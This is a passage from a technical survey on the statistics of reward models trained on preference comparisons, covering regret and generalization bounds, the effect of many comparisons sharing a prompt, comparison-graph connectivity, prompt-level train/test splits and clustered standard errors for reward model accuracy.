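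Let $E$ be the squared error of the learned rewards, summed over responses and averaged over prompts. Theorem 2.5 bounds the regret by a constant times $E^{1/(3-2\alpha)}$. The proof splits prompts by whether the best response leads the second best by at least a threshold $\eta$. Prompts with a smaller lead are rare, and a wrong choice on them adds little regret. On the other prompts, a wrong choice requires errors that add up to at least $\eta$, which happens with probability of order $E/\eta^2$ by Markov's inequality. Choosing $\eta$ to balance the two contributions gives the bound.

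A sharper argument gives a better exponent. The reward lost by a wrong choice is at most the sum of the errors on the chosen and best responses, so the regret is at most $\sqrt{2E}$ without any margin condition. The published bound for this case is of order $E^{1/3}$, which is larger when $E$ is small. With the condition, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the regret from close prompts by $\sqrt{2E}$ times the square root of their share, and the regret from the others is at most $2E/\eta$. Balancing these terms gives a bound of order $E^{1/(2-\alpha)}$.

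Luo and colleagues prove that $E$ is of order $N^{-k/(2k+d)}$ up to logarithms. The exponent is half the one that Zhou, Huang and colleagues obtained for squared loss. With $d=10$ inputs and $k=2$, the rate is $N^{-1/7}$. The table shows how many times more comparisons are needed to halve the regret under each bound.

| $\alpha$ | Published exponent, $1/(3-2\alpha)$ | Sharper exponent, $1/(2-\alpha)$ |
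|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2,100,000 | 16,000 |
| 0.5 | 16,000 | 1,450 |
| near 1 | 128 | 128 |

Clear preferences therefore help a great deal in theory, but the rates stay slow. The theorem also prescribes an unrealistically large network. For 10,000 comparisons, 10 inputs and $k=2$, it would have about 40,000 layers, each about a million units wide, whereas the networks in the experiments had 3 to 13 layers. In simulations with two possible responses, replacing the preference probabilities of 10% to 80% of the training comparisons with values between 0.4 and 0.6 increased regret. This is consistent with the theory that clearer preferences reduce regret, but it does not test the exponent in the theoretical rate.

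The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to the average loss over the $N$ comparisons, so it needs them to be independent.

### Bounds that assume independent triples

Other guarantees state the assumption openly. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study what happens when a language model trains against a reward model and its responses drift away from those the judges compared. They retrain the reward model with weights. Each comparison's weight is the probability of its two responses under the current language model, divided by their probability under the original one. If the weights are at most $W$ and the loss is at most $M$, the excess risk over the best reward model in the class is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

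$$W\left(4\,\mathfrak R_N(\mathcal F)+M\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}\right),$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the class of reward differences. Setting $W=1$ gives the bound for ordinary reward modelling. The weights can be enormous for long responses. If the current model gives every token of two 100-token responses 5% more probability than the original did, their comparison has a weight of about 17,000.

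*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) gives each comparison its own margin $\rho_i$. For linear rewards with weight vectors and feature differences of length at most 1, it bounds the misordering rate by the average margin loss plus

$$\frac2N\sqrt{\sum_i\frac1{\rho_i^2}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}N}.$$

A few comparisons with small margins can dominate the first term. With 10,000 comparisons, the term is 0.04 if every margin is 0.5, but it rises to 0.13 if one comparison in ten has a margin of 0.05 instead. The sample size in the confidence term is again the number of comparisons.

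Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, want to preserve disagreement among judges. They train an ensemble of $J$ reward functions so that the share preferring one response matches the share of judges who prefer it. Their Theorem 4 assumes $N$ independent samples, each with its own prompt, two responses and a group of judges. If the comparison functions have VC dimension $V$, the average squared training error differs from its expected value, for every ensemble at once, by at most

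$$\sqrt{\frac{2d'\ln(eN/d')}N}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}},\qquad d'=20(V+1)J\ln\big(2(V+1)J\big).$$

The expected value includes a constant because each comparison has only a few judges. With four judges and an even split of opinion, this constant is 0.0625 even for a perfect ensemble, but it does not affect which ensemble is best. For eight linear reward functions on 4,096 features, the width of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, $d'$ is about 7.3 million. It then takes about 1.5 billion comparisons for the bound to fall below 0.25, the largest possible squared error of always predicting an even split.

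Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, use hidden variables for the weight a judge gives to each objective, such as safety or helpfulness, and for features of each response. Their PAC-Bayes bound, also for independent triples, limits the misordering rate to the training rate plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{D+\ln(1/\delta)+\frac52\ln N+8}{2N-1}}.$$

Here $D$ is the sum, over all $N$ triples, of how far the learned distribution of the hidden variables is from its prior, so it grows with $N$. If each triple contributes 0.5 on average, the extra term is at least 0.5 for any $N$.

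This bound is never below 1/2. Under the prior, the two responses have the same distribution of features, so the model misorders them at least half the time. By Pinsker's inequality, moving from the prior to the learned distribution can reduce the misordering rate on triple $i$ by at most $\sqrt{D_i/2}$, where $D_i$ is the triple's contribution to $D$. The average misordering rate on the training triples is therefore at least $1/2-\sqrt{D/(2N)}$, and the bound's extra term is larger than $\sqrt{D/(2N)}$. Since a coin flip has an error of 1/2, the theorem cannot support the paper's claim of a tighter generalization guarantee than that of an ordinary reward model.

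### The same bound with shared prompts

Many preference datasets have several comparisons per prompt. PersonalLLM, one of the four datasets that Halpern and colleagues use, has 263,256 comparisons from 9,402 training prompts, or 28 per prompt. We can adapt the bound of Ackermann and colleagues to such data. The adaptation is our own derivation.

As in the stability argument for grouped data, the independent unit is a prompt with all its comparisons, and we assume every prompt has the same number of comparisons. Replacing one prompt and its comparisons changes the average loss by at most $M/m$, so the confidence term from McDiarmid's inequality depends on the number of prompts $m$, not the total number of comparisons $N$.

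For symmetrization, we exchange whole prompts. As with regrouping, the largest deviation over the class is at most the average of the deviations we would get by taking one comparison from each prompt. This replaces $\mathfrak R_N$ with $\mathfrak R_m$. For $W=1$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(\hat s)-\inf_{s\in\mathcal S}R(s)\le4\,\mathfrak R_m(\mathcal F)+M\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}m}.$$

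For linear rewards in $[-5,5]$, with features of length at most 1 and weights of length at most 5, $M\approx10$ and the complexity on $k$ comparisons is at most $10/\sqrt k$. The two versions of the bound for PersonalLLM at 95% confidence are as follows.

| Independent unit | Sample size | Complexity term | Confidence term | Total |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Comparison | 263,256 | 0.078 | 0.053 | 0.13 |
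| Prompt | 9,402 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

Both terms grow by a factor of $\sqrt{28}\approx5.3$. A model that gives every response the same reward has a Bradley-Terry loss of $\ln2\approx0.69$, so the corrected bound is useless, while the uncorrected one seems informative. The correction is a worst case, like the dependency-graph bound. If the prompts have unequal numbers of comparisons, the sum of their squared shares of the comparisons replaces $1/m$ in the confidence term.

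### When reusing responses helps

Overlapping comparisons also help, because they let a reward model combine evidence from different pairs. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) considers $K$ responses in which every pair receives the same number of independent judgements. Estimating each pair's preference separately uses only that pair's judgements, whereas a scalar reward model estimates a response's reward from all $K-1$ pairs that contain it. The upper bound on the worst error over all pairs is larger for the separate estimates by a factor of order $\sqrt K$, or about 4 for 16 responses. This advantage depends on preferences following scalar rewards, because no scalar model can represent a cycle of preferences.

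How much evidence passes between responses depends on how the comparisons connect them. Draw a graph with the responses as vertices, and let $p_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons that are between $i$ and $j$. The standard measure of connectivity is

$$\lambda_2=\min\Big\{\sum_{i<j}p_{ij}(w_i-w_j)^2:\ \sum_iw_i=0,\ \sum_iw_i^2=1\Big\}.$$

If $\lambda_2$ is close to zero, two quite different sets of rewards imply nearly the same preferences on the compared pairs. Luo and colleagues require $\lambda_2$ to stay above a constant, and their error bound is proportional to the inverse of that constant. In the design with a single comparison of D with C, $1/\lambda_2$ is about $0.75N$, or 7,500 for 10,000 comparisons. If judges compare all six pairs of the four responses equally often, $1/\lambda_2$ is 1.5.

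The next table compares designs for ten responses by $\lambda_2$ and by the effective number of comparisons in the dependency-graph bound.

| Design | Comparisons | $N/\chi$ | $\lambda_2$ |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Five disjoint pairs | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Chain | 9 | 4.5 | 0.011 |
| Ring | 10 | 5 | 0.038 |
| One response against the other nine | 9 | 1 | 0.111 |
| All pairs | 45 | 5 | 0.222 |

Comparing one response with all the others is the worst design for estimating a model's average loss on new responses, but the second-best here for estimating the rewards of these ten. Disjoint pairs give independent losses, but no comparisons link responses from different pairs. A model with shared features can still learn from disjoint pairs because the features provide that link.

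Pukdee and colleagues extend connectivity to any model class. For two reward functions in the class, they divide the average squared disagreement on the training pairs by the within-prompt variance of the functions' difference on the test distribution. The connectivity $\lambda$ is the smallest such ratio. It reduces to $\lambda_2$ when every response has its own free reward, and to the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix for linear rewards. For independent triples, their error bound for reward differences is proportional to $1/\lambda$.

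Whether an error changes the order of two responses depends on the margin, the true reward difference $\Delta^*$. An estimate can reverse a pair only if its error is at least as large as the margin. Markov's inequality then gives, for every $t>0$,

$$\text{accuracy}\ge P(|\Delta^*|\ge t)-\frac{\mathbb E(\hat\Delta-\Delta^*)^2}{t^2}.$$

If 90% of test pairs have a margin of at least 1 and the mean squared error is 0.05, the accuracy is at least 85%.

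This was tested on real preference data by training four linear reward heads on frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with 10,000 pairs from a different dataset. All four were evaluated on the same UltraFeedback test set, where the preferences came from a separate reward model. The margins below are those of the learned rewards, and all figures are averages over five random seeds.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity ($\times10^{-4}$) | Test accuracy |
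|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margin but the best connectivity, and it beats the two datasets that emphasize safety. UltraFeedback has good connectivity and the largest margin, and it does best. This pattern fits the theory, but four datasets are too few to separate the effects of margin and connectivity from those of other differences. UltraFeedback also benefits from matching the test data, and the datasets' labels come from different sources. Connectivity does not explain the order of the two safety datasets, since the one with about a quarter of the other's connectivity has the higher accuracy.

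In synthetic experiments, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was poor, but good connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing comparisons to improve connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

### Bounds that are informative for large networks

None of these guarantees gives a useful bound for a large network trained on a realistic set of comparisons. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives useful bounds in a related setting, where language models train on tasks whose answers are checked by a program, for example by running unit tests. The bounds apply to the trained model's accuracy on new prompts.

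Their bound uses a compressed description of the change that training makes to the model's weights. The PAC-Bayes prior halves the probability of a change for every extra bit in its description, so a change of $C$ bits costs about $C\ln2$. Let $\hat A$ be the average accuracy on $m$ independent prompts with $K$ sampled answers each. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the accuracy on new prompts is at least

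$$\hat A-\Big(1+\frac1{\sqrt K}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln2+2\ln C+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The answers depend on the model under evaluation, not only on the training data. In the proof, each answer is a fixed function of the prompt, the model and random noise that does not depend on the model, and the noise counts as part of the data.

More answers per prompt lower the penalty only up to a limit. For a change that takes 7,000 bits to describe and the 456,285 mathematics problems in their data, the penalty is 0.146 with one answer per prompt and 0.082 with 64. It cannot fall below 0.073 without more prompts or a shorter description.

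To make the description short, the method first trains a teacher model without a tight limit on its size, which does not loosen the bound. It then trains a student with very few trainable parameters to imitate the teacher, and rounds those parameters to five levels. On Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, the student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy exceeded that of the untrained model by 9–51% across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, and was within 6–11% of the student's accuracy. The usual low-rank update gave a vacuous bound even at rank 1.

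A preference-trained reward model would need a different loss but not the noise construction, because its training responses do not depend on it. We can average its misordering rate over the comparisons under each prompt and treat the $m$ averages as independent. The same compression argument then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(s)\le\hat R(s)+\sqrt{\frac{C\ln2+2\ln C+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

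The main difficulty is the small number of prompts. With the 9,402 training prompts of PersonalLLM, a penalty of 0.1 at 95% confidence allows a description of about 250 bits, or roughly 100 weights with five levels each. Treating its 263,256 comparisons as independent would seem to allow 7,600 bits. A linear head with 4,096 one-bit weights would have a penalty of 0.39, so a training error of 20% would give a bound of 0.59, worse than the 0.5 error of guessing. Reducing that penalty to 0.1 would take about 143,000 prompts. As in the stability bounds, the features must come from other data; otherwise, the description must include the changes to them.

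A program that checks answers always gives the same verdict, but if judges choose the better response only 75% of the time, no reward model can have a misordering rate below 25% on their choices. The bound also holds only for responses from the same source as the training comparisons. Training a language model against the reward model changes the language model's responses, so we then need either new comparisons or weights like those of Ackermann and colleagues. These weights multiply the penalty by up to $W$.

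## Shared prompts in reward model training and testing

Developers who treat comparisons as independent data can go wrong both when they train a reward model and when they measure its accuracy.

### Overfitting in a single pass

Ouyang and colleagues trained the InstructGPT reward model in 2022 on labellers' rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts. When they shuffled the resulting comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. It did not overfit when they put all the comparisons for each prompt into the same batch. They report "much improved validation accuracy and log loss" but give no figures.

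With nine responses to a prompt, each response appears in eight of the 36 comparisons. They explain that shuffling scatters these comparisons over different batches, so one pass updates the model on the same response up to eight times. The model already tended to overfit after one ordinary pass, and the repeats add up to several passes. With all 36 comparisons in one batch, the model makes a single update using all of them and scores each response once, which takes 9 evaluations instead of 72.

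Extra passes over the data led to overfitting even when the comparisons were grouped into batches of 64 prompts, with up to 2,304 comparisons per batch.

Grouping the comparisons affects optimization by changing the order in which training uses the data. This is separate from the statistical effect of dependence. The prompts, responses and labels are the same whether or not they are grouped, so grouping adds no information and the effective number of comparisons stays the same.

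The stability argument for stochastic gradient descent suggests that the difference between shuffling comparisons and grouping them by prompt depends largely on batch size. For a convex loss, the bound on one prompt's influence over a pass is proportional to the prompt's total weight in the batches. Suppose each prompt has 36 comparisons and the step size is the same for both methods. If a shuffled batch holds 64 comparisons and a grouped batch holds 64 prompts, each prompt has 36 times as much total weight in the shuffled pass. If both kinds of batch hold 2,304 comparisons, the weights and bounds are equal. Any remaining difference would come from effects outside the bound, such as later updates that reinforce what a neural network has already memorized about a response.

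The InstructGPT loss also divides by the number of pairs under each prompt, so a ranking of nine responses counts as much as a ranking of four, instead of six times as much. This reweighting may explain part of the improvement, since Lan and colleagues found the same kind more stable in web search.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, trained a reward model on scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses, with five hypotheses per scientist. The model overfit similarly when they used all ten pairs per scientist, with training accuracy near 90% and test accuracy below 60%. They then kept only the four consecutive pairs (first with second, second with third, and so on), arguing that the other six follow by transitivity, which is true if the hypotheses are in order of rating. With this change, each hypothesis also appears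 in at most two comparisons instead of four.

With the four pairs, training and test accuracy were close, but the same kind of model reached only about 61% test accuracy before further tuning, so the gap may have closed mainly because training accuracy fell. Dropping pairs also discards labels that grouped batches would keep.

### What current recipes do

Recipes from 2025 and 2026 mostly avoid updating on the same response many times. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) follow the InstructGPT approach in *Cheems*. Their Chinese-language training set has 27,861 prompts, 5.3 responses per prompt on average, and 332,370 comparisons. They put all the responses to a prompt in one batch when possible and move any that don't fit to later batches. This loses some comparisons, but no response appears in two batches.

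Other recipes use one comparison per prompt, so that $N=m$. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a common pipeline in which a reward model scores about five responses to a prompt, and only the best and the worst form a training pair. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trains on two responses per prompt, and one pass over the data gave better results than longer schedules. Large reward models can therefore overfit on a second pass even when no two comparisons share a prompt.

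*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* still recommends 4 to 8 responses for each of 50,000 to 100,000 prompts and only one training pass. These rules of thumb are not based on experiments.

### More prompts or more responses per prompt

The clearest experiment on reusing prompts is in *Tulu 3* (2024), which used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Adding comparisons with new prompts improved the model. The developers then kept 64,000 prompts fixed and drew more pairs from the four responses to each, which raised the number of comparisons to 180,000 and then 383,000. This brought no significant gain, and scores fell slightly on tests of reading, mathematics and instruction following.

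Statistically, the extra pairs should have helped a little. In the earlier example with four responses per prompt, the six pairs together provided as much information as 2.4 independent comparisons. But the *Tulu 3* tests measure the final language model, so they cannot show whether the extra pairs added little information or whether repeated responses caused overfitting that cancelled the benefit.

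*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) offers evidence for the same conclusion from a very small experiment. The task was sonnet writing, scored by overlap with reference texts. Training on 65 pairs from 65 prompts raised the score by 0.28 points, to 41.74. With 325 pairs from 65 prompts, no epoch of training improved on the starting model. The paper attributes this to repeated prompts with only slightly different rejected responses. A difference of 0.28 points on so little data could easily be noise.

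Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the benefit of a learned reward model grows as prompts are added. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and split them into 300 pairs per prompt, using each response once. They labeled the pairs with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and trained smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on those labels. On 128 new prompts, the gain in true reward from choosing responses with the learned model grew roughly like $\sqrt{\ln N}$, a form that explained 97–99% of the variation.

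They derive the same form from a simple model in which every response has an independent true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a share $p$ of all responses suits a given prompt, $N$ comparisons allow an average gain of at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pN)}.$$

For $p=0.001$, doubling $N$ from 150,000 to 300,000 raises this limit only from $3.4\sigma$ to $3.6\sigma$. Disjoint pairs cannot reach the limit in this model. Each response has only one comparison, so the best choice is the winner of some pair, whose expected gain is $0.56\sigma$. The proof that gains can keep growing uses every pair within a fixed set of responses. The experiment used disjoint pairs and still found growing gains, so its reward models must have learned features that carry over between responses. The experiment did not test whether adding pairs under the same prompts would do worse than adding new prompts.

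In some datasets, label quality matters more than the number of comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports almost no gain from adding 12 million uncurated comparisons, while a model trained on 290,000 curated ones beat the best earlier open reward model. Differences in label quality this large can hide the effect of sharing prompts.

None of these experiments fixes the number of comparisons and varies only the number of prompts. The regret experiment of Lee and colleagues doesn't either, since it used 800 training prompts throughout. Advice on how many prompts a fixed number of comparisons should cover therefore rests mostly on theory.

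*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) treats the later stage in which a language model generates responses and trains against the reward model. If every response costs the same and a new prompt costs nothing extra, its bound strongly favours more prompts over more responses per prompt. In practice, the language model must process a new prompt before it can respond, but it can reuse that work for further responses. Suppose processing a prompt costs as much as generating $c$ responses. A bound with one term proportional to $1/\sqrt m$ and another, with the same constant, proportional to $1/\sqrt{mK}$ is then smallest at

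$$K=c^{2/3}.$$

If a prompt costs as much as 8 responses, the best number of responses per prompt is 4, and if it costs as much as 27, the best number is 9. The same calculation applies to labelling if $c$ measures the time a judge needs to understand a prompt. According to the paper, the bound is conservative because it does not separate variation between prompts from variation within them.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, ask how many candidate responses to generate when only the best one and one rejected response form the training pair. Let $F$ be the share of all responses to the prompt that are no better than a given response. If the rejected response is an independent random draw and no single response is likely, the learned rewards of two responses differ by

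$$(K-1)\ln\frac{F}{F'}.$$

The log-odds of preferring a response at the 90th percentile to one at the median are 0.59 with two candidates and 4.1 with eight, which correspond to preference probabilities of 0.64 and 0.98. Comparisons therefore become clearer as $K$ grows, but comparisons among weaker responses become rare, which reduces connectivity. Both responses in a training pair come from the worse half only if all $K$ candidates do, which has a probability of 1/4 with two candidates and 1/256 with eight.

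They advise generating more candidates when labels are scarce and fewer when generating responses is the bottleneck. Their experiments on synthetic and real preference data support the predicted effect of the amount of data.

### Splitting the data by prompt

To estimate accuracy on new prompts, a developer has to hold out whole prompts with all their comparisons. A random split of the comparisons puts the same prompts, and usually the same responses, in both the training and test sets.

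Suppose labellers rank nine responses to each prompt and the developer holds out 10% of the comparisons at random. The training labels then often determine the held-out ones, because if A beat B and B beat C, A must beat C. About 73% of the held-out comparisons can be inferred this way from two training comparisons. A lookup table that used these inferences and otherwise guessed would be 87% accurate on the test set but 50% accurate on a new prompt. With four responses per prompt, it would still be 72% accurate on the test set.

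Holding out individual responses breaks these chains. The test then measures accuracy on new responses to the training prompts, which is the fixed-prompt setting described earlier. This accuracy can still be higher than accuracy on new prompts.

A split by prompt can still overstate how well a model generalizes if similar prompts end up on both sides. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues split the data by customer, removed prompts that shared a long opening passage with another, and accepted at most 200 prompts per customer. More recent studies usually report a split by prompt, as Aouad and colleagues do. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) sets aside 1,000 prompts that do not occur in its pool of training comparisons.

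Labellers are another source of dependence. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on the preferences of four. The models' accuracy was 72.4% on the preferences of labellers from the training groups and 69.6% on those of the held-out group.

Prompts in public test sets may also have appeared in the training data of the models being tested. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite prompts from six public benchmarks, then selected the comparisons on which two reward models disagreed most. The resulting ranking of ten reward models differed considerably from the one on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. Overlap with training data is only one possible reason, since selecting disagreements also changes the test, and a single language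 model judged which response was better.

### Error bars that count prompts

A split by prompt removes the bias, but the test comparisons still depend on each other. Suppose a reward model is right on 70% of 3,000 test comparisons, six under each of 500 new prompts. If the comparisons were independent, the standard error of this accuracy would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{3000}}\approx0.0084.$$

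As in the example of 12,000 comparisons, an average correlation of $\rho$ within prompts multiplies the variance by $1+5\rho$. At $\rho=0.3$, the factor is 2.5 and the standard error is 0.0132.

| Correlation within a prompt | Effective number in precision | Standard error | 95% margin, percentage points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.0084 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 0.0102 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 1,200 | 0.0132 | 2.6 |
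| 1 | 500 | 0.0205 | 4.0 |

If comparisons that share a prompt have a correlation of 0.3, it would take 1,250 prompts with six comparisons each to reach the standard error that the formula for independent comparisons gives for 500 such prompts.

In practice, one can compute the standard error without estimating the correlation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, for tests of language models whose questions come in related groups. Let $a_k$ be 1 if the model gets comparison $k$ right and 0 otherwise, and let $\bar a$ be the accuracy. Apart from a negligible correction, the formula is

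$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac1N\sqrt{\sum_{\text{prompts}}\Big(\sum_{k\text{ under the prompt}}(a_k-\bar a)\Big)^2}.$$

At 70% accuracy, a prompt with all six comparisons right contributes $(6\times0.3)^2=3.24$ to the outer sum. One with four right and two wrong contributes $(4\times0.3-2\times0.7)^2=0.04$. The more often the model gets a prompt's comparisons all right or all wrong, the larger the standard error.

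Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on question-answering tests. The last column gives the correlation that would produce the ratio if all groups were the same size.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Implied correlation |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DROP (questions about shared passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM (the same questions in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
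| RACE-H (questions about shared passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

These tests show that the correlation varies too much between datasets for a single standard correction to suit them all, although they do not involve reward models. *evalci* (2026) provides clustered standard errors and paired tests in a Python library.

The benchmark of Wen and colleagues gives indirect evidence that reward models' errors cluster by prompt. One part has 7,838 comparisons from 1,146 prompts, an average of 6.8 per prompt. Their own reward model gets 85.7% of these comparisons right. If its errors were independent and equally likely on every comparison, and every prompt had the average number of comparisons, it would get every comparison right for about 35% of prompts. Unequal numbers of comparisons per prompt could raise this to at most 44%, but the reported figure is 50.8%.

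Many papers still report only the average over comparisons. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy this way and counts two models as tied if their accuracies are within one percentage point, which is less than one standard error in the example above.

Miller recommends comparing two models on the same test set by applying the clustered formula to the difference between their scores on each question. Suppose a second reward model is right on 73% of the 3,000 comparisons, with the same correlation of 0.3 within prompts. If the two accuracies are treated as independent, the 3-point difference has a standard error of 1.8 points and is not significant at the 5% level. But the two models tend to make errors on the same prompts. If the correlation between the two measured accuracies is 0.5, the standard error falls to 1.3 points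 and the difference is significant.
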